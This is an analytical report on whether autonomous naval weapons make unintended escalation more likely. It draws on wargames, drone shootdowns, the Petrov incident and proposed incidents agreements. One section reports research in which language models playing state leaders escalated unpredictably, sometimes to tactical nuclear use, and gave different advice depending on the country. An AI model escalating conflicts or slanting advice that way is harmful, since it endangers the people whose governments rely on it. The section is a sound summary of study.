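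A recall link can help restrain an autonomous vessel, and it may not need much capacity. Leys suggests a "jus ad bellum switch", after the Latin name for the law on resorting to force. Very-low-frequency radio, which navies use to reach submarines, carries far too little information to steer a vessel, but it could signal whether a war was on. If the vessel received no confirmation of war within a set time, such as 72 hours, it would switch to a defensive setting.

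An enemy could jam the signal or try to forge it. Leys answers that a jammed vessel could still defend itself, and that wrongly firing may break the law while wrongly holding fire does not. This is a good answer for a submarine that is hunting warships, but restricting the vessel to self-defense would not have saved the patrol boat. State A's vessel was already on a defensive setting when it fired, and its software had classified the situation as an imminent attack.

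A vessel's default setting for lost contact matters as much as its communications link. Scharre distinguishes "fail-safe" weapons, which stop engaging when they lose contact, from "fail-deadly" weapons, which carry on. Holding fire by default would be safest for State B's sailors, but it would also let State B disable State A's patrols with a jammer. State A might therefore prefer a default that allows a vessel to fire only after it has been hit.

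Governments could also keep autonomous weapons out of certain waters. CNAS acknowledges that this is hardest to arrange where it would help most, because a government that withdraws its vessels from a disputed area may seem to be giving up its claim. States A and B could include a clause in their agreement saying that staying out does not affect either state's claim. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 protects rival territorial claims in a similar way.

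### Pressure to match the other side's speed

Suppose State A's officers take 30 seconds to approve a shot, and State B then introduces software that takes 5 seconds. State A may lose a fight because it is slower, even if its officers make better decisions. CNAS quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

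If State A automates too, both sides take 5 seconds. Neither has an advantage, and both have lost 25 seconds in which someone might have noticed a mistake. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by automating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had automated. The same pressure can lead governments to cut testing short. The pressure can exist even if the other side hasn't automated, because a navy that cannot see its rival's software may loosen its rules in response to a rumour that the rival has automated.

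Governments may be able to resist the pressure to delegate authority to fire. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) examines the nuclear version of this problem, in which a government that fears losing a fast conventional war might delegate launch authority in advance. It notes that leaders usually want to keep their options open on escalation, and that armed forces want weapons that work. It also predicts that a country will take fewer risks with AI the more confident it is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. Similarly, at sea, State A can accept a slower rule if it can lose a vessel without losing the dispute.

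An agreement to keep people in control of fire would remove some of the pressure to automate, but only if it did not endanger the side that honored it. Before the First World War, the rules of naval warfare generally required a warship to stop a merchant ship and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to sink, and the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A promise to wait 30 seconds before answering a missile would probably collapse for the same reason.

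### Rules of the road for rival navies

Rivals have had more success with rules about visible behaviour. In May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The American and Soviet navies had been harassing each other's ships for years, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It bans ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships. Ships must also signal their manoeuvres, and the governments must give notice of dangerous activities and meet regularly to review incidents.

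A ban on aiming weapons removes a provocation and makes the signs of hostile intent more reliable. If harmless ships never point their guns at anyone, a pointed gun is much stronger evidence of an attack. In the exchange between the two uncrewed craft, the ban would have stopped State A's vessel from aiming its gun at a range of 1,500 metres.

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model, mainly for the sea and the air. As CNAS describes it, the agreement could include:

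- rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet foreign forces
- notice of plans to send such craft into disputed areas
- military talks to settle questions about their behaviour
- a hotline for incidents as they happen

They see a second precedent in maritime prize law, which for centuries governed whom captains could attack and how they had to treat the crews. Captains were often out of contact with their governments for months, so the rules had to work without new orders.

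The main advantage is that State B could check compliance by observing whether the vessel kept its distance and where it pointed its gun, even though it could not inspect State A's firing condition. This check works less well for rare encounters than for ordinary ones, because a vessel may behave perfectly for 500 days and still contain a rule that will cause it to sink a boat on the 501st.

CNAS argues that states should write the agreement down so that everyone knows what to expect, though it would not have to be legally binding. The best rules would be self-enforcing, because a side that broke them would hurt itself. A soldier who shoots enemies trying to surrender gives the rest a reason to fight to the death. Similarly, if a navy promised that its vessels would not fire first and they did, foreign captains would have a reason to shoot at them on sight.

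The record of such agreements is mixed, though even one that fails to prevent a clash can limit it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement has a good reputation, but the United States and the Soviet Union signed it when their relations were already improving. The United States and China made agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. India and China had agreed on restraint along their disputed border, and their soldiers still fought there in 2020. The soldiers mostly avoided firearms, which according to CNAS probably kept deaths down.

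An incidents agreement for autonomous weapons has been proposed but not adopted. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to study whether one was feasible. After a workshop on the subject, one participant thought that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before it. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then discussed measures for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. In 2026 *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* still listed an incidents agreement as an option for governments. However, War on the Rocks reports scenario exercises in which such measures seemed ineffective once a full-blown crisis had begun.

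### How automation could steady a crisis

The same article suggests that uncrewed systems could make such a crisis more stable, partly because a government that loses a machine has no deaths to avenge. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling explained that if the Soviet army attacked the small US garrison in Berlin, the soldiers' deaths would commit the United States to further action. The loss of a drone cannot commit a government in the same way. The Forge cites wargames and surveys by Erik Lin-Greenberg in which the loss of a drone drew a milder response than the loss of a crewed aircraft.

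Uncrewed weapons could also weaken the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. If State A risks only cheap uncrewed vessels by waiting, it has less reason to strike first. State B then has less reason to expect an attack, and so less reason to launch one. Leys therefore argues that autonomous weapons with the right rules could make unintended wars less likely.

A government may also control machines more tightly than crews. If the radio links work, a minister could order every vessel to hold fire at once, without worrying about a frightened or angry captain. Better sensors could also help, and CNAS notes that governments may miscalculate less often if AI gives them a clearer picture of each other's forces. Leaders might also be more careful with autonomous weapons than with ordinary ones because they consider the autonomous ones dangerous.

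The main objection is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. The Forge argues that leaders send uncrewed craft where they would not send pilots, and attack other countries' uncrewed craft more readily. In February 2018 Iran flew an armed drone from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and then bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during that raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. Iran plausibly would not have sent a crewed aircraft, but that is a guess. Attacks on aircraft and bases with people in them did follow within hours of the drone's loss.

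The calming effect also depends on whether the side that is hit loses people. If State B sinks State A's uncrewed vessel, State A has no deaths to avenge and can wait. But State B has as much reason for anger when that vessel sinks one of its crewed patrol boats as it would if sailors had fired the gun.

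## Evidence on automation and escalation

No known war began because an autonomous weapon fired. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was used in a war already in its fifth year. The evidence on whether such weapons cause escalation is therefore indirect, and comes from wargames, surveys, simulations with language models, and real incidents in which people controlled the weapons. Much of it concerns remotely piloted drones, which have nobody aboard, as with State A's vessel, but do not fire by themselves.

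### Losing a machine and losing a crew

The clearest experiment on automation and escalation is the set of wargames in Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022). Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team played the planning staff of a US air headquarters and had 30 minutes to advise its commander. In the scenario, a fictional state had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. The rest of the scenario was identical.

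None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, flights further from the border or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. Two of the teams that lost a crew wanted to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

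This is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the probability that exactly those three would get the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. The games are much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. Even if half of all such teams would recommend a strike over a drone, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four declined.

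Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot survived, so the officers were not reacting only to a death.

The drone teams joked about their loss, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill. But they also worried that ignoring the loss would invite attacks on crewed aircraft. One team planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threatened force if Katunia fired again. Those escorts would put pilots back in danger, so a crisis that starts with the loss of a drone may still lead to deaths.

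The players were American and mostly military, and no opposing team reacted to their plans. A president might care more about public opinion, and another country's officers might be quicker or slower to retaliate. Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken as losses mount, especially in a country with few drones.

This restraint may lead governments to shoot down more drones, because they expect no retaliation. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but make each conflict less likely to escalate. The overall risk depends on both effects. If an incident with a drone is one-fifth as likely to escalate as one with a crewed aircraft, the total risk falls only if there are fewer than five times as many incidents. Nobody has reliable figures for either ratio.

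### Iran and the US drone, June 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone had been over international waters, while Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. According to The Forge, President Trump cancelled a planned strike on Iran less than an hour before it was due, and the United States instead launched a cyberattack on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

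According to The World (2022), the use of a drone rather than a crewed aircraft kept the incident from starting a wider war. Trump's remarks support this. He said "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made a big difference. But he also objected to the 150 deaths he expected from the retaliatory strike, and might have hesitated for that reason even if the aircraft had been crewed.

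The Forge treats the same incident as another case of moral hazard, in which the lack of a crew encouraged Iran to fire. An Iranian commander's later statement also gives this some support. He said his forces could have shot down a crewed US patrol aircraft nearby, with 35 people on board, but chose not to. If he was telling the truth, the lack of a crew made the attack more likely and the response milder, as in the pattern Lin-Greenberg describes in his book, although the US still came within an hour of bombing Iran.

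Other shootdowns allow a rough comparison.

| Incident | Loss | Response |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea shoots down a US reconnaissance plane, April 1969 | 31 Americans killed | Large US military mobilisation, but no strike |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian drone, October 2015 | No deaths | No visible retaliation |
| Turkey shoots down a Russian jet, November 2015 | Pilot killed | Airstrikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
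| Iran shoots down a US drone, June 2019 | No deaths | Strike cancelled, cyberattack instead |

The two Turkish cases are the best match because they involve the same countries and happened a month apart. But Russia had denied that the drone was its own, and such a denial is much harder to make when the other side has a pilot's body. The 1969 case shows that a government may choose not to retaliate even after losing 31 people.

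The American response to Iran also changed when someone died. In December 2019 a rocket attack killed an American contractor in Iraq, and the United States bombed the Iranian-backed militia it blamed. A few days later, after a crowd had attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The embassy attack makes it impossible to say how much of the American response was due to the contractor's death.

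People decided to fire in all of these cases. The cases are evidence about how governments respond to losing a machine, but not to being fired at by one.

### RAND's wargame of 2020

The American think tank RAND designed a wargame to find out whether decisions at machine speed lead to escalation at machine speed. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, set it in a future where China dominates East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it. All of them have AI and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, gives this account of the moves:

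1. The United States launches a cyberattack that cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, with little effect.
2. The United States and Japan hold a naval exercise near the disputed Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences on full automatic. China only watches.
3. China's AI sends a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans cannot see the point of it, and the blockade fails.
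4. China begins unrestricted submarine operations and sinks an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan send forces to hunt the submarines, and China shoots down their uncrewed aircraft.
6. The United States and Japan sink a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
7. China fires missiles at both fleets, causing casualties. The fleets withdraw and China declares victory.

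The game stopped there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next. Yuna Huh Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the researchers had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. The first deaths ended that possibility, and Wong said "it was a different game after that."

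RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The moves only partly support that conclusion. China's AI first confused the Americans with the one-ship blockade, because the order made no sense to them rather than because it came too fast. The first deaths came when the United States and Japan sank a crewed submarine, which seems to have been a deliberate decision by the side that relied more on human judgement. They had lost only machines by then, which is also a reason not to read too much into the drone experiment.

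This was one game, and RAND did not run another without autonomous weapons for comparison. The game can show that a path to escalation is plausible, but not how likely that path is or whether people alone would have avoided it.

RAND's most useful finding distinguishes who makes the decisions from who is in danger. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, RAND considers escalation least likely when people decide and machines are exposed to attack, roughly the American and Japanese approach, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed, as on the Chinese side. However, the safer arrangement left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

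RAND's distinction concerns the mix of people and machines within one force, but in the sinking of the patrol boat, the dangerous mix spans two forces. State A's software makes the decision at machine speed, and the deaths of State B's sailors create pressure to retaliate.

The players also changed their weapons' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A government might do the same in a real crisis by announcing that its vessels will now fire without waiting for approval. This threat works only if the rival notices and understands it. In the game, China took no visible action when the ships near the Senkakus were switched to full automatic. If State B missed such a signal, the crew of its next patrol boat would approach as usual, unaware that the vessel had become more dangerous.

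### Petrov and the value of delay

Stanislav Petrov's refusal to report a missile attack on 26 September 1983 is the best-known case of a person interrupting an automated warning. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. Relations with the United States were very bad, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear an attack.

Petrov had only minutes to decide. Soviet ground radars could not yet have detected incoming missiles, so he had no independent check on the satellites. He reported a false alarm, though he later said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even. That left time for radar to confirm that no missiles were coming, without his superiors first hearing that the country was under attack.

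The case shows that a person added a useful delay, but it is not certain that he prevented a war. He had no authority to launch anything, and the officers and political leaders above him could also have doubted the alarm.

By contrast, the airliner shot down that same month is evidence that a person in the loop may not take the opportunity to doubt. The fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, later said he had seen the rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of aircraft. He fired anyway because he had orders and thought the aircraft could be on a military mission.

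State A's watch officer had even less opportunity than Petrov to question the warning. Petrov was suspicious because the system reported so few missiles. The officer had only twenty seconds to think of a similar clue about the patrol boat, such as State B's habit of inspecting unknown vessels. A minute's delay would probably have helped more than an extra person at the screen.

### Whether people excuse a killing blamed on software

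State B's response depends partly on whether its leaders and public believe that the sinking was a mistake. They might believe this more readily if no officer had selected the boat as a target. But they might also be angrier, because State A had let a machine decide whether their sailors lived or because "the software did it" sounds like an excuse.

Existing experiments mostly leave open whether a country responds differently when its people are killed by an autonomous weapon rather than by a crew. Lin-Greenberg varied what the United States lost but not who or what had fired. A suitable experiment would keep the deaths the same and tell some participants that a crew had fired and others that an autonomous weapon had. A third group could be told that the other government blamed a malfunction. No published study is known to have run such an experiment with officials or officers from the country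 that suffered the deaths.

Such a study would not need to be large. If 80% of participants would support retaliation against a crewed ship and 60% against an autonomous one, about 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The total would be roughly the number Lin-Greenberg surveyed. Officers are also easier to recruit than ministers, although ministers would decide whether to believe State A.

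*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) describes a wargame that resembles the patrol-boat example. It gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China in which a new US weapon on full automatic fire misfires and kills Chinese personnel. The players then choose the US response, which puts them in State A's position. The game can therefore help show whether a government whose weapon has killed by mistake will try to calm the crisis or prepare for a fight, but not whether the victims' government would accept an apology.

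### Simulated advisers and leaders

Lamparth and colleagues also gave their scenario to language models. The models' choices broadly matched the human players' but differed significantly on particular actions, and the researchers urged caution about following the models' advice. Several other studies have had language models make the decisions in a simulated crisis. These studies are relevant because State A or State B might ask a language model what to do after the sinking. They test advisers or simulated leaders rather than weapons that obey fixed rules, such as State A's vessel, which could not decide to blockade a port or threaten a nuclear strike.

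Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm. The simulations started from a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to build up arms. Even from the neutral start, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to about 26. A few simulations included nuclear strikes.

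These models are now several generations old, and the result depends on how researchers instruct them. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the experiment with two simple changes that needed no retraining, and escalation fell substantially. Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 foreign-policy scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*. The models' recommendations were often less escalatory for China or Russia than for the United States or Britain. State A and State B could therefore get different advice from the same model about the same sinking.

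Newer models have not reliably escalated less. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders of nuclear-armed states. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one of each model against itself. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in or withdrew, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline.

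The 95% figure does not forecast how governments would behave, because Payne gave the models a list of actions that included nuclear use, and no lives were at stake. The game's accidents are closer to the patrol-boat example. In 86% of the games, an action turned out more severe than the one the model had chosen. After such an accident, a leader has to decide whether to back down or act as if the escalation had been deliberate, as State A's minister would on the morning after the sinking.

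The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 wargame about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. A council of people and a council run by generative AI each advised the United States in separate games against the same human team, which played China. The AI council was more cautious, but China invaded in the AI council's game and backed down in the human council's game. With only one game for each council, this difference could easily be due to chance. The result still illustrates that counting one side's aggressive actions is a poor measure of stability, because restraint can encourage the opponent.

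The escalation could come from the texts the models learned from, which include many stories about wars, from the wording of the prompt, or from the range of actions the researchers allow. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. They conclude that nobody knows the cause and call for research to find it. Until the cause is known, a government cannot tell whether a model that behaved well in one simulation will do so in a slightly different crisis.

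### What the evidence implies for States A and B

There is fairly good evidence that governments tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of people. It comes from a controlled experiment, a larger survey and several real incidents, though nearly all of the experimental evidence comes from Americans. If State B had sunk State A's uncrewed vessel, State A would probably have protested or sent an escort. This supports a rule that uncrewed vessels may fire only after being fired on.

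The sinking of the patrol boat reverses those positions. State B has lost sailors, so its officers resemble the teams that lost the MC-12 crew, and at least some of them would probably recommend force. But the MC-12 teams also tried to limit the damage. One chose to hit a single missile site, and another chose military hangars, hoping to avoid casualties.

State B could go further in that direction by sinking one of State A's three other uncrewed vessels, which would answer the deaths without killing anyone. The drone studies suggest that State A might accept the loss. The sinking could still be an unlawful reprisal. It would also endanger State B's sailors, because any crewed boat sent to attack the vessel would satisfy the same firing condition. This danger is another reason for State A to disarm all three vessels, even if it expected to lose one.

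Deaths clearly make restraint harder, as they did in RAND's game and in the drone experiment. It is much less certain that mistaken fire is harder to excuse when it is automated than when a crew is responsible. Iran refused to believe that the *Vincennes* shooting, which a human captain ordered, was a mistake. Without an experiment that varies who fired, nobody can say whether State B would be more forgiving if an officer had sunk its boat.
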